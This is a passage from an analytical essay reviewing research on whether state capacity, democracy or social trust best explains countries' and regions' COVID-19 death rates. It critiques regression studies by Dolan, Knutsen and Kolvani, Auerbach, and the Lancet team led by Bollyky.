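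Those are large effects, though less consistent than the paper suggests. Serikbayeva and colleagues describe the effect as significant in every version of the model, but in their main table it is not significant in the version that adds only the two government policies. Neither policy had a clear effect of its own, which again fits the idea that adopting a rule is different from carrying it out. Countries that Freedom House rated "not free" also had lower death rates, but this difference was no longer significant once the model included doctors and hospital beds.

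*Political and Social Correlates of Covid-19 Mortality* (Dionne, KC and colleagues, 2020) also found that countries with more effective governments had fewer reported deaths in June 2020, using control variables chosen by an automatic procedure. *Explaining international differences in excess mortality due to Covid-19* uses a harder test, excess deaths, in countries that produce almost 99% of the world's income. Like the other studies, it has many plausible explanations to compare and few countries. It therefore uses Bayesian model averaging, which combines the results of many regressions with different sets of explanations and gives more weight to the regressions that the data support. The rule of law and the control of corruption were robust predictors of excess deaths.

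Neither of these is quite state capacity, since a government can be honest and law-abiding and still slow.

### Dolan's arch

The regressions above assume that each additional unit of capacity has the same proportional effect. *Trust, state capacity, and the epidemiological mystery of Covid*, by the economist Ed Dolan (2022) for the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, found a relationship that does not fit this assumption. Dolan used data from the Legatum Institute in London to build an index of administrative, security and fiscal capacity for 152 countries. He compared it with infection rates from a *Lancet* study of 177 countries, which had adjusted the rates for factors such as climate and population density.

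Dolan found no straight-line relationship, but he found an arch when he added the square of capacity to the regression, which allows the line to bend. Infection rates rose with capacity among the weakest states, peaked near the average and fell among the strongest. Reported deaths followed the same pattern. The arch remained when he removed outliers such as Qatar, Russia and Iraq, added income to the regression, or used Hanson and Sigman's index in place of his own. He warned that some curve will fit almost any scatter of points, so the arch means little without a causal explanation.

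Dolan's explanation is that greater state capacity has two opposing effects on deaths. What he calls facilitative factors, mainly better hospitals and preventive care, reduce deaths. Contravening factors raise the number of deaths, or at least the number recorded. Strong states count their dead more accurately and have older populations. Their people may also have had less immunity from past exposure to other infections, though Dolan found only weak evidence for this and calls its role controversial.

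Accurate counting can produce an arch even if a stronger state always means fewer deaths. In this example the numbers are invented.

| | Actual deaths per 100,000 | Share counted | Reported deaths per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak state | 300 | 10% | 30 |
| Average state | 250 | 60% | 150 |
| Strong state | 100 | 95% | 95 |

To test the explanation, Dolan put both sets of factors into one regression, together with their interaction:

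reported deaths = a + b × facilitative + c × contravening + d × (facilitative × contravening) + error

As Dolan expected, b was negative and c was positive. The interaction term d was negative, meaning that a good health system reduced reported deaths more where the population was old and deaths were counted carefully. This term also produces the arch. Both factors rise with capacity, so their product rises roughly with the square of capacity, and its negative coefficient bends the curve downwards. The model accounted for about 40% of the variation in reported deaths. Before Dolan controlled for the contravening factors, countries with better health care had seemed to do worse.

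That fit is somewhat inflated because reported deaths are on both sides of the equation. Dolan measured the accuracy of counting as reported deaths divided by estimated excess deaths, then used it to help explain reported deaths. In a follow-up article for the Niskanen Center, he found the arch in excess deaths as well, so undercounting can't be the whole explanation. Some weak states may have lost fewer people because they had so few old people. But the excess-death estimates come from IHME, whose model uses health care quality as an input. They are limited evidence for the weakest states, which have the fewest death records.

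Belmonte and Magnani separated the two forces more directly, using reported cases up to June 2020 across Colombian municipalities and then across countries. Colombia is a useful case because its local governments differ greatly in capacity and the central government left testing to local health-care providers. In the regressions with direct measures of each, better health-care capacity was associated with fewer reported cases, and better capacity to gather information with more. The two capacities also reinforced each other, which suggests that finding cases helped officials contain the virus. Belmonte and Magnani don't claim to have shown cause and effect, since places with good administration also tend to have more travel and trade.

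Dolan's arch suggests that more general capacity helps mainly in countries that already have a good deal of it, not that weak states handled the pandemic better. The tracing example shows one way this could happen, since an outbreak still grows when tracing is only nearly good enough. Even high capacity didn't guarantee a good result. The United States ranked 14th on Dolan's index, and all 13 countries above it had lower infection rates.

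### Capacity or wealth?

In Dolan's data, the correlation between state capacity and income per person is 0.87. He tried to separate the two by looking at countries whose capacity was higher or lower than expected for their income. If capacity itself saves lives, the countries with higher capacity than expected should have had fewer deaths than his model predicted.

Across all 152 countries, those with more capable states did not lose fewer people. Dolan puts more weight on the pattern within regions. In East Asia and the Pacific, capacity was a quarter of a standard deviation higher than income would predict, and excess deaths were almost a full standard deviation lower than the model predicted. Latin America had somewhat less capacity than its income would predict and more deaths. But Eastern Europe had more capacity and more deaths, which he thinks may be due to low trust. Eighteen oil-exporting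 countries had far less capacity than their income would predict, but their excess deaths were close to the world average.

These exceptions make the regional argument unconvincing. With only a handful of regions, at least a few would fit by chance, and East Asian countries have much in common besides well-run governments. The full sample is more informative, and it shows no sign that capacity had an effect separate from wealth. But wealth may have helped partly because it pays for capable administration, in which case the two are not really rival explanations.

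### Comparing places within one country

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by comparing regions within one country, which share a national constitution, head of government, border policy and vaccine supply, and usually count deaths in much the same way. If the more capable regions lost fewer people, national regime type cannot explain the difference.

Auerbach and her co-authors chose to study American states partly because cross-country research had given conflicting answers. They cite three studies that linked better governance to better pandemic results, including one by Liang and colleagues and one by Serikbayeva and colleagues. They also cite a study by Toshkov and colleagues that found the reverse. Auerbach and her co-authors suspect that the results conflict partly because the World Bank's index mixes capacity with other things.

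The paper's own measure starts from outcomes that any state government would want, such as low crime, high literacy and low infant mortality. A statistical model then estimates the single underlying trait that best explains why states tend to do well or badly on all of them. New Hampshire and Minnesota score high, and Mississippi scores lowest. The pandemic outcome is the average percentage of excess deaths from April to December 2020.

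Two pairs of states illustrate the result. Mississippi had 13.8% excess deaths, while West Virginia, also rural and conservative, had 4.6%. New York had 13.1%, while Massachusetts, also wealthy and liberal, had 2.5%. All four adopted the same five measures: limits on gatherings, stay-at-home orders, and the closure of schools, non-essential businesses and restaurants. But Mississippi ranked 50th for capacity and West Virginia 24th, while New York ranked 26th and Massachusetts fifth. Across all 50 states, higher capacity was associated with fewer excess deaths after Auerbach and colleagues controlled for age, race and the governor's party. The result also held when they controlled for wealth, population density or the date the virus arrived.

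On average, states that adopted more of the five measures did not have fewer excess deaths. The measures were associated with significantly fewer excess deaths only in states with high capacity. Among states that adopted all five, predicted excess deaths are about 8 percentage points lower in the top quarter for capacity than in the rest. Stay-at-home orders, the measure that depends most on enforcement, account for most of the difference.

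This is the most direct evidence for the enforcement mechanism, but it is not strong. The interaction term, which tests whether the measures worked better in capable states, has a p-value of 0.07. If capacity made no difference to how well they worked, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time, slightly above the usual 5% threshold. The data also contain little variation in adoption, since 48 of the 50 states adopted at least three of the measures.

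A more basic doubt is that the measure of capacity, which includes infant mortality, crime and literacy, reflects poverty and poor health as well as government. People in poor health were more likely to die of COVID-19, so Mississippi might have had a high death rate in 2020 even with excellent administrators. Auerbach and her co-authors respond that dropping any one indicator barely changes the ranking and that the result holds after controlling for social vulnerability. The first check doesn't help much if all the indicators share the problem. More conventional measures of government, such as the professionalism of the legislature and the number of state employees per person, hardly correlate with theirs.

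Their results on vaccines are perhaps more persuasive, because poor health in the population should not slow a delivery programme. By 1 April 2021, before federal rules took over, the more capable states had distributed more doses and fully vaccinated a larger share of their people. The result also held after controlling for the previous year's flu vaccination rate, a rough measure of willingness to be vaccinated.

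*State capacity impact on COVID-19 mortality in Brazil* (Araújo and Ferreira, 2024) found that some kinds of state capacity were good for survival and others were bad. The study counted reported deaths in Brazil's 450 health regions, which are groups of neighbouring municipalities that plan care together, for the first 29 weeks after each region's first case. The average was 5.84 deaths per 10,000 people. For each kind of capacity, the study compared deaths in regions above the median with deaths in regions below it that had similar income, age structure, poverty and public finances.

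| What the regions had more of | Difference in deaths per 10,000 | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Federal payments for good primary care | −1.35 | 0.001 |
| Municipalities in health consortia | −0.82 | 0.08 |
| Schooling of health managers | −0.69 | 0.08 |
| Federal money for the pandemic | +0.80 | 0.19 |
| Intensive-care beds for COVID-19 | +0.85 | 0.03 |
| Life-support equipment | +0.86 | 0.04 |

The first result is large, at nearly a quarter of the average death rate. The federal government paid municipalities more if their primary-care teams did well in assessments, so Araújo and Ferreira treat the payments as a measure of primary-care quality. Good local clinics could monitor suspected cases and get seriously ill people to hospital in time. Municipalities in health consortia pool services and buy supplies together, including protective equipment.

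Intensive-care beds almost certainly did not increase deaths. Brazil's beds and equipment were concentrated in large cities, where the virus also spread most. The count also includes beds that officials set aside for COVID-19 patients during 2020, and officials probably set aside more beds where more people were falling ill.

Population size may also distort the favorable results. Araújo and Ferreira did not match regions by population, and the smaller ones tended to have better primary care, more consortia and lower death rates. Some of the apparent benefit of good primary care could therefore come from living in a less populous region. This is less of a concern for the education of health managers. Managers in larger regions had more schooling, which should have made education look harmful, yet regions with better-educated managers had fewer deaths. That result is only marginally significant,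 however, and all the Brazilian figures rely on reported deaths.

The Italian data cover more years and include a better measure of outcomes. In *Better Politicians, Fewer Deaths?*, Fontana, Guccio and colleagues (2025) used municipal deaths from all causes between 2004 and 2023. They trained a machine-learning model on the years before the pandemic, separately for each local labour market, to predict how many people would have died without it. The gap between predicted and actual deaths measures how well each place withstood the crisis and recovered. Comparing a municipality with its own past removes lasting differences, such as an older population or more polluted air, that distort comparisons between countries.

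Municipalities with better institutions did better on this measure. The quality of local politicians mattered most among the components of the institutional quality index. This fits awkwardly with a pure capacity argument, because Fontana and colleagues' index covers both the people who make decisions and the administration that carries them out. In Fukuyama's terms, some of the effect would count as leadership.

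### Would capacity work the same way in an autocracy?

The United States, Brazil, Italy and Colombia are all democracies, where local politicians face elections and journalists can question the death count. Comparisons within these countries cannot show what a capable administration does without those pressures. Russia is the only autocracy with comparable regional evidence here, and the research the Cato Institute published examined how much each region undercounted its deaths, not how many lives its administration saved.

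Regional comparisons also leave out decisions that only a national government makes, such as closing borders or approving vaccines. This is a serious omission for China, because a comparison of its provinces could capture any differences in how competently they tested people and ran their hospitals, but would miss the effect of the national government's abrupt exit from zero-COVID, which may have caused more deaths than those differences.

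## Does regime type still matter once state capacity is counted?

Regime type hardly varies within a country, so only a comparison between countries can show whether democracy adds anything to a capable administration. The comparison has to include both regime type and state capacity, or researchers will mistake the effects of the administrations democracies tend to have for effects of democracy itself. Knutsen and Kolvani ran the fullest test of this kind, covering up to 175 countries and deaths up to 26 September 2021. They expected the effect of each factor to depend on the other.

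### Why democracy might need a capable state

To keep deaths low, a country needs leaders who want to act and officials who can carry out their decisions. Knutsen and Kolvani argue that democracy mainly provides the will to act and state capacity provides the ability, so neither achieves much alone.

Elections supply part of the will to fight an epidemic. A leader who has to face voters has a reason to act if enough of them care about the epidemic, even if the leader cares little. Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus had little to fear from voters. He recommended vodka against the virus, his government dropped a mask mandate less than two weeks after introducing it, and he stayed in power. Trump lost the 2020 election, and Knutsen and Kolvani think his lax response may have lost him critical votes, but one election fought over many issues is weak evidence. Electoral pressure is also slow, since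 elections are years apart and infections can double within days. And it pushes leaders towards what voters want, which was not always caution.

Free information should help too, and Wuhan shows how suppressing it can help a virus spread. In December 2019 and January 2020 the authorities detained health workers who raised the alarm and censored social media. For much of January the city's health commission reported no evidence that the virus passed between people and no infections among health workers. About five million people left Wuhan before the travel ban. Many would have travelled for the New Year holiday anyway, but they had no honest official warning. Matthew Kavanagh, whom Knutsen and Kolvani cite, argues that this suppression let the virus spread so far that drastic measures became necessary.

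China had considerable state capacity at the time. After SARS it had built an advanced network for reporting infectious diseases, meant to connect doctors with the central government. The network was of little use once officials began silencing the doctors. But free information didn't guarantee early action in Europe and America. Knutsen and Kolvani put more weight on what happens later, when nobody is sure which policies work. They expect democracies to choose better policies once they react, and to change course sooner when new evidence comes in, because critics can say openly that a policy is failing.

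Knutsen and Kolvani accept that autocracies can act faster and more forcefully. But a capable state may not need harsh measures. If officials carry out rules on masks, distancing and large events competently, people will mostly follow them, and these mild rules can achieve much of what a Wuhan-style lockdown would. As capacity rises, the advantages of autocracy should therefore shrink, while those of democracy should grow because competent officials can act on what accountable leaders decide.

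### What the averages show

Knutsen and Kolvani measured democracy with the Polyarchy index for 2019, which ranged from 0.02 in Saudi Arabia to 0.91 in Denmark in their sample. They measured state capacity with V-Dem's score for impartial administration, rescaled to run from 0 for Libya, the lowest, to 1 for Denmark, the highest. They avoided broader democracy indices because some include the rule of law or the quality of the bureaucracy, and they wanted to separate democracy from state capacity.

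More democratic countries reported more deaths, with a correlation of 0.43, but the correlation between democracy and excess deaths was −0.11. State capacity followed the same pattern, with correlations of 0.27 for reported deaths and −0.22 for excess deaths. The 91 countries that scored at least 0.5 on democracy reported 116 deaths per 100,000 people, about three times the 39 reported by the 81 countries that scored lower. But the more democratic group had an estimated 51 unreported deaths per 100,000, and the more autocratic group 152. Reported and unreported deaths together came to about 167 per 100,000 in the democracies and 191 in the autocracies.

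Neither factor explains much without further information. A regression with only democracy and capacity accounted for 6% of the variation in excess deaths. The main specification adds income, population, population density, life expectancy and the share of people over 65, which raises this to 23%. For excess deaths per 100,000 people the result is:

excess deaths = a − 20.29 × democracy − 322.52 × capacity + controls + error

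Moving from the lowest capacity to the highest therefore goes with about 320 fewer deaths per 100,000, more than the average country's entire excess of 182. No country makes that move, so a smaller change is more informative. Suppose one country has a capacity of 0.4, a little below average, and another has 0.8, and they are alike in everything else in the equation. The second should have 0.4 × 322.52 = 129 fewer deaths per 100,000, or 12,900 fewer in a country of ten million people.

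Now suppose the two countries have the same capacity, but one scores 0.3 for democracy, slightly below Iraq or Pakistan, and the other scores 0.9, about the same as Denmark. The second should have about 12 fewer deaths per 100,000 (0.6 × 20.29), or about 1,200 fewer in a country of ten million. The margin of error, worked out from the published figures, runs from roughly 115 fewer deaths per 100,000 to 90 more, so the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

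The comparison is much the same when both factors are measured in standard deviations. An increase of one standard deviation in state capacity is associated with 74 fewer deaths per 100,000, and the same increase in democracy with 5 fewer. This supports the claim that capacity mattered more than regime type. It doesn't establish that regime type had no effect, because the margin of error for democracy includes an advantage nearly as large as the benefit of capacity in the example, as well as a substantial disadvantage.

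The near-zero average for democracy also reflects two large differences in the death counts that almost cancel out. With the same control variables, going from the bottom to the top of the democracy scale was associated with 137 more reported deaths per 100,000 and 154 fewer unreported ones. A researcher who relied on official figures would conclude that democracy caused many deaths.

### How firm is the capacity result?

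Knutsen and Kolvani repeated the analysis with Hanson and Sigman's capacity index. Without control variables, capacity had no clear relationship with excess deaths, and the estimate pointed towards more deaths in capable states. With the controls, higher capacity was associated with 335 fewer deaths per 100,000, close to the original result. The likely reason is that capable states have older populations, which hides their advantage unless the regression adjusts for age. The result therefore depends on choosing the right controls.

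Changing the capacity index also changed the estimate for democracy. Moving from the bottom to the top of the democracy scale was associated with 122 fewer deaths per 100,000 under the new index, compared with 20 fewer under the old one. Neither estimate is statistically significant, but they would give quite different impressions of how much democracy matters.

The Economist's model uses democracy scores to estimate excess deaths, so using its estimates to test the effect of democracy is partly circular. Knutsen and Kolvani avoided most of this problem in a separate check on 81 countries, using figures based on official death records. Going from the lowest to the highest state capacity was still associated with 177 fewer excess deaths per 100,000 people, and democracy made no detectable difference. This version of the average result is more trustworthy, though it leaves out most of the weakest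 states. For the same 81 countries, The Economist's estimates give a difference of 537 deaths per 100,000, three times as large. Such a large gap, even in countries with death records, is a good reason not to rely on the exact size of any of these effects.

### Where democracy helped and where it did not

So far the equations assume that democracy has the same effect in Denmark as in Libya. To test this, Knutsen and Kolvani added the product of democracy and capacity to the regression, and the share of variation explained rose from 23% to 31%. The estimates became:

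excess deaths = a + 354 × democracy + 139 × capacity − 876 × (democracy × capacity) + controls + error

The effect of democracy is now 354 − 876 × capacity, so it depends on the state. It is zero where capacity is about 0.40. Below that level, more democratic countries had more excess deaths, and above it they had fewer. Using the same two countries as before, with the more autocratic and less capable case as the starting point, the equation predicts these differences in excess deaths per 100,000:

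| | Capacity 0.4 | Capacity 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy 0.3 | Starting point | 50 fewer |
| Democracy 0.9 | 2 more | 258 fewer |

Greater capacity is associated with 50 fewer deaths in the more autocratic country and 260 fewer in the more democratic one. Democracy makes almost no difference at the lower level of capacity but is associated with 208 fewer deaths at the higher level. A country needs both to get most of the benefit, as expected from the argument about will and ability.

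The margins of error are wide here too. The harm from democracy is statistically significant only where capacity is below about 0.2, roughly the level of Egypt or Bosnia and Herzegovina. The benefit becomes significant at around 0.6, near Mexico or Poland, and between those levels regime type has no detectable effect. Capacity has no detectable effect in the most autocratic states and becomes significant only once the democracy score reaches about 0.35. The table's estimate of 50 fewer deaths is therefore not statistically distinguishable from zero.

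The pattern held when Knutsen and Kolvani used Hanson and Sigman's index of state capacity, used other measures of democracy, and counted deaths only through the end of 2020. It is also consistent with Auerbach and her co-authors' finding that, among American states, pandemic rules were associated with fewer deaths only where the state government was capable.

I have two doubts about the result that the paper's checks only partly remove. -- 

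The most capable states are mostly democracies, so the prediction for capable autocracies is based on few countries. Singapore or China can be an exception to that prediction without changing the equation much.

Dolan also found a bend in the relationship between capacity and deaths, with capacity helping mainly at the upper end. Because democracy and capacity rise together, their product behaves much like capacity squared, so the interaction term could reflect this bend rather than an effect of democracy. Knutsen and Kolvani found the same general pattern when they compared high-capacity states with low-capacity ones and democracies with autocracies. This eases the concern, but a regression with both the product and the square of capacity would be a more direct test.

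Fukuyama could accept much of this, since he never claimed that capacity was enough and he expected results to vary more among autocracies. But it is harder to reconcile with his statement that regime type does not matter, because here regime type matters a lot among the states he most admired.

### Other tests, and why they disagree

Studies in which autocracies did better mostly cover the first months of the pandemic and use reported deaths. Cepaluni, Dorsch and Branyiczki, writing for the blog Transforming Society, describe an autocratic advantage that lasted from the outbreak to September 2020 and was not due to the performance of democracies with populist governments.

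In *Authoritarian and democratic states, the COVID-19 pandemic* (*Journal of Public Policy*, 2024), Ha et al. used data up to 10 December 2020, just before vaccination, and split countries at the average Freedom House score. The freer group averaged 165 reported deaths per million people and the less free group 33, although their rules were about equally strict (59 and 61 on the 100-point scale). Reported deaths also rose more steeply with strictness in the freer group. Ha et al. concluded that authoritarian governments had achieved better results, but said unreliable data was probably the most important of the possible explanations.

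That conclusion is weak. Governments tighten their rules when deaths rise, as Ha et al. acknowledge, so a link between strictness and deaths is poor evidence of whether the rules worked. They control for population, density, income and past disasters but not for age or state capacity, and age alone could produce much of the gap. Their best evidence is that they got similar results with estimates of excess deaths for 159 countries. But for countries without good records, those estimates come from WHO's model, which uses reported deaths as an input, so they may carry over some of the undercounting.

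The studies in which democracies did better mostly use excess deaths as their measure. *Democratic quality and excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Martín-Martín, Correa and colleagues, 2024) compares 80 countries in 2020, using a 0-to-10 democracy index from the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research firm. Each extra point on the index was associated with 222 fewer excess deaths per million, after controlling for income, health spending, globalisation, temperature, age and obesity.

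The index is the average of five scores, one of which measures how well the government functions, so much of the apparent benefit of democracy could be a benefit of capacity. Martín-Martín and colleagues ran a separate regression for each score, so we can compare how many fewer deaths are associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each.

| Part of the index | Fewer excess deaths per 100,000 |
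|---|---|
| Political culture | 65 |
| Functioning of government | 42 |
| Civil liberties | 31 |
| Elections and pluralism | 23 |
| Political participation | 14 (not significant) |

Elections are the core difference between a democracy and an autocracy, but they had the weakest of the significant effects. Political culture had the strongest, and it largely measures whether citizens accept democratic institutions and their decisions. Martín-Martín and colleagues would answer that the parts belong together, because elections without a working government or a supportive public do not make a strong democracy. That definition is reasonable, but it rules out asking whether democracy or capacity mattered more. The five regressions also can't separate the scores' effects, because each includes only one score. And 59 of the 80 countries count as democracies on this index, so the sample includes few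 of the regimes that Martín-Martín and colleagues criticise.

Jain, Clarke and Beaney studied the same question in *Association between democratic governance and excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic*. The first version of their paper covered 78 countries to May 2021, used the same index, and found a similar effect of 26 fewer excess deaths per 100,000 for each point. The effect was nearly twice as large in high-income countries and not detectable in poorer ones, as we would expect if democracy and capacity interact and rich countries tend to have more capable states. The published version used V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index instead, which suits this question better because it does not score how well a government functions. But it still includes the rule of law and limits on the executive, which overlap with an impartial administration.

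Evidence from other epidemics also favors democracies. McMann and Tisch (2021), in *Democratic Regimes and Epidemic Deaths*, estimate that democracy lowers deaths from epidemics by about 70%, other things being equal. They trace the effect to free and fair elections and limits on the executive, which is close to the accountability argument. The result does not carry over easily to 2020, because ordinary epidemics are usually fought with vaccines, clean water or better hospitals, and rarely by confining a whole population, the measure at which autocracies are supposed to have the advantage.

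### Islands

The latest test, the 2026 preprint *Democracy’s crisis advantage seems conditional*, suggests that democracy's effect depended on geography. It compares excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 in 163 countries, 29 of them islands or states that share an island. It measures democracy with V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index and controls for income, population and the Global Health Security Index.

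Across all 163 countries, more democratic ones had significantly fewer excess deaths, but almost all of that association came from islands, where the estimated effect was about twelve times as large as elsewhere. The regression uses the cube root of the death rate, so the effect in deaths depends on the starting rate. For a country that would otherwise lose 100 people per 100,000, a democracy score 0.2 higher on a scale from 0 to 1 lowers the predicted deaths to about 41 on an island and 94 elsewhere, and the drop to 94 is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Before adjustment, non-island democracies also had clearly fewer deaths, but income, population and preparedness accounted for most of that advantage.

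One plausible explanation is that island governments had more choice. An island can keep a virus out by closing its ports and airports, as New Zealand did, so the quality of that decision matters a great deal. A country with long land borders and a virus already circulating has fewer options. If this explanation is right, the good judgement that democracy is supposed to encourage had more effect where one early decision could prevent most of the deaths.

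The difference between islands and other countries remained statistically significant whichever country the analysis left out, and it barely changed when the regression allowed for differences between world regions. But 29 islands are a small group, and many of the democratic ones, such as Australia, New Zealand and Iceland, are also remote, rich and well governed. The regression controls for income but not for the quality of administration, so some of the island advantage may be due to state capacity. The death estimates add to this uncertainty because they come from IHME, whose model takes the quality of health care into account.

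The democracies do not seem to have given up income for their lower death rates. After adjustment, growth in income per person was not clearly related to democracy in 2020 or 2021, on islands or elsewhere, though with so few islands a fairly large loss could go unnoticed. The preprint also finds that seven autocracies dominated by a single ruler did worse than other countries.

### Two factors that rise together

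Separating the effects of democracy and state capacity is hard partly because countries that have one usually have the other. In the island preprint's data, democracy has a correlation of 0.797 with low perceived corruption, a proxy for good administration. The two measures therefore share nearly two-thirds of their variation, and a regression can use only the remaining third or so to estimate the effect of either with the other held constant.

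With a correlation of 0.8 between regime type and state capacity, the margin of error around each effect is about two-thirds wider than it would be if the two were unrelated. Data from 163 countries then give only about as much precision as 60 countries would without that correlation. Many of the most informative cases are unusual, such as Singapore, which has a strong administration without fully competitive elections, or democracies whose officials are badly corrupt. These countries may differ from the rest in other ways that affected deaths.

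Someone who thinks capacity mattered more can reply that democracy and capacity overlap only partly. If they were two names for the same thing, a regression that included both would find no clear effect of either. Knutsen and Kolvani included both, and once they added the controls, capacity kept a large and statistically significant effect with each index, while democracy did not.

A defender of democracy can answer that when two causes overlap this much, the effects of both tend to be attributed to the one that is measured better. The estimate for democracy was six times larger with Hanson and Sigman's index than with V-Dem's impartiality score, so it clearly depends on which measure of capacity is used. The impartiality score may also include some of democracy's effect, because impartial treatment by officials is partly a matter of rights and the rule of law, and an autocrat can have an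 efficient administration that favors his friends.

### If democracy builds capacity

The second obstacle would remain even with perfect measures. Holding state capacity constant is right if capacity came from something other than democracy. But if democracy produced it, holding it constant removes part of democracy's effect, which is a mistake when the aim is to estimate the whole effect.

The size of the problem is easy to see from Knutsen and Kolvani's own figures. They imply that a regression of excess deaths on democracy alone would find about 66 fewer deaths per 100,000 at the top of the democracy scale than at the bottom. When they added capacity and no other variables, the estimate became 77 more deaths. Neither figure can be told from zero, but the sign has changed. The difference arises because countries at the top of the democracy scale have, on average, about 0.67 more capacity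 than countries at the bottom, and in this regression that much capacity goes with about 143 fewer deaths:

77 − (0.67 × 213) ≈ −66

If democracy produced the extra capacity, it deserves credit for preventing those 143 deaths per 100,000, and the relevant estimate is 66 fewer deaths. If the capacity would have existed anyway, the relevant estimate is 77 more. The regression cannot distinguish between these cases because both produce the same data.

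Those who think state capacity came before democracy can point to history. The Song dynasty sent officials to relieve a famine a thousand years before China held anything like a competitive election, and several of Asia's strongest administrations grew up under authoritarian governments. *State First, Then Democracy*, a 2017 paper by Michelle D'Arcy and Marina Nistotskaya that Knutsen and Kolvani cite, uses land registers to explain how well governments provide public services, because a state can keep such registers only if it has officials across its territory. On this view, democracy needs a capable state to work well, and a fair comparison of regimes has to hold state capacity constant.

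Those who think democracy builds capacity can point to the ways it makes officials impartial. Newspapers expose officials who take bribes, courts overturn arbitrary decisions, and opposition parties campaign on both. The island preprint treats good administration as one of the ways democracy saves lives. For that reason, and out of concern that corruption and democracy overlap, it does not control for corruption when estimating democracy's effect. But it does control for income and preparedness, which may also depend partly on how a country is governed, so its estimate could still understate democracy's full effect.

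Controlling for variables that look harmless can be the same mistake. Knutsen and Kolvani discuss a 2021 study by Gokhan Karabulut and colleagues, who controlled for government censorship and found that democracies had higher infection rates but lower death rates among the infected. Censorship is part of what makes a government autocratic, and it can affect deaths by hiding the danger from people, so controlling for it compares democracies with hypothetical autocracies that have a free press.

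Both accounts of capacity are probably true of some countries, and data from 2019 alone cannot show how much each contributes. How much that matters depends on the reader's purpose. A health minister preparing for the next pandemic can improve an administration within a few years but cannot change the regime, so the minister needs to know what capacity does under the existing one. A citizen who wants to know whether democracy is worth defending has more reason to care about its total effect, including any gradual effect on state capacity.

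Democracy may affect pandemic performance through more than state capacity. What Knutsen and Kolvani call the will to act is close to what Fukuyama calls leadership, and the political culture that Martín-Martín and colleagues found so important resembles trust. If elections tend to produce leaders who take a threat seriously and citizens who go along with them, then leadership and trust are also partly results of regime type, and Fukuyama's three factors do not compete with it. But he was right to treat leadership and trust as separate causes if democracies have no more of either than autocracies do.

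## Did trust matter more than administrative competence?

In his first essay on the pandemic, Fukuyama called trust in government the most important factor. The best-known evidence for this view is *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022), a study of 177 countries in *The Lancet*. It tested 28 national characteristics against infections and deaths up to 30 September 2021. Countries whose people trusted one another and their government had fewer infections. Electoral democracy and government effectiveness had no statistically significant link with infections, or with deaths per infection.

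### How the Lancet study worked

Bollyky and colleagues used IHME's estimates of infections and deaths in each country. They analysed infections separately from deaths per infection, because a government can be good at preventing infections but bad at treating the sick, or the reverse. Taiwan and Vietnam kept infections low, but a fairly large share of the people who caught the virus died. Georgia and Qatar had many infections but few deaths per infection.

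Bollyky and colleagues first adjusted for differences that governments could do little about. For infections, these were the season, income per person, population density and the share of people living less than 100 metres above sea level. They also included the number of local bat species that carry related coronaviruses, as a rough guide to whether people might have some earlier immunity. They used a regression to estimate how infections varied with these factors, then calculated what each country's infection rate would have been if it had been average on all of them. For deaths per infection, they adjusted for age, body weight, smoking, air pollution and several other factors. Age alone accounted for 46.7% of the variation in deaths per infection.

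Bollyky and colleagues then compared these adjusted rates with each of the 28 indicators, one at a time. At the usual 5% threshold, an average of 1.4 of the 28 would pass by luck even if none of them mattered. They therefore divided 5% by 28 and counted a link with infections or deaths as significant only if its p-value was below 0.0018. Interpersonal trust, trust in government and low corruption passed this test for infections, but the measures of health-care capacity and pandemic preparedness did not.

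Interpersonal trust explained 16.5% of the variation in infection rates, trust in government 7.4%, altitude 5.4% and income 4.2%. About 60% remained unexplained, and the true figure is probably higher because the calculation assumes that the two kinds of trust do not overlap.

### How far ahead was trust?

*Pandemic Preparedness and COVID-19* (Frame 2023), a doctoral dissertation by one of the study's two lead authors, lists the estimates for all 28 indicators on a common scale, where a negative number means fewer infections.

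| Indicator | Estimated link with infections | 95% uncertainty interval |
|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal trust | −0.67 | −0.94 to −0.42 |
| Trust in government | −0.25 | −0.36 to −0.11 |
| Government effectiveness | −0.16 | −0.34 to −0.01 |
| Government corruption | +0.14 | +0.05 to +0.27 |
| Electoral democracy | −0.08 | −0.25 to +0.07 |

Interpersonal trust has by far the largest estimate. The estimate for trust in government is not clearly larger than the one for government effectiveness, since their intervals mostly overlap. The estimate for effectiveness is also slightly larger than the one for corruption, which passed the test because it was more precise. The study is therefore only weak evidence that competence did not matter. *Political and Social Correlates of Covid-19 Mortality*, the 2020 paper that supplied several of the indicators, had found that interpersonal trust, trust in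 government and effective government were all associated with fewer deaths.

The two-step method also puts competence at a disadvantage. Bollyky and colleagues removed the effect of income from infections but not from the 28 indicators. Because capable states are usually rich, the first step also removed much of any benefit of their capacity. If government effectiveness correlates with income as strongly as Dolan's capacity index does (0.87), the second step would capture only about a quarter of the link between effectiveness and infections among equally rich countries (1 − 0.87² = 0.24). Estimates for trust shrink in the same way, but probably by less if trust follows income less closely.

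The comparison also uses different sets of countries. The World Bank rates government effectiveness in all but one of the 177 countries, but the survey behind the interpersonal trust figures covers only 75. The study's most striking result, on trust, therefore leaves out most of the world's countries.

### The Denmark thought experiment

Bollyky and colleagues estimated how many fewer infections the world might have had if every country had at least as much trust as Denmark, which they place at the 75th percentile. That level of trust in government might have reduced infections by 12.9% (range 5.7% to 17.8%), and that level of interpersonal trust by 40.3% (range 24.3% to 51.4%). They put the global infection rate at 433 per 1,000 people, or more than 3 billion infections, so the larger reduction would mean well over a billion fewer.

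Denmark is a good example only for trust in government. The 75th percentile for interpersonal trust is 32.9%, far below what surveys usually find in Denmark. The scenario therefore assumes less interpersonal trust than the comparison with Denmark suggests. It requires only about a third of people in each country to say that most people can be trusted, compared with about a fifth in the median country.

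Both figures hold only if trust reduces infections. Bollyky and colleagues state this condition and say they did not design the analysis to identify causes. News coverage of a result like "40% fewer infections" can easily omit the condition.

### How trust might have prevented infections

If trust did reduce infections, it must have changed what people did. Bollyky and colleagues tested whether it was linked to vaccination and reduced movement. They tested vaccination only in upper-middle-income and high-income countries, because many poorer countries could not get enough doses. Coverage was higher where people trusted one another and the government, and where officials were less corrupt. Using smartphone data, they measured each country's largest drop in movement below its normal level in 2020 or 2021. Movement fell further in less corrupt countries, but the size of the drop was not linked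 to either kind of trust.

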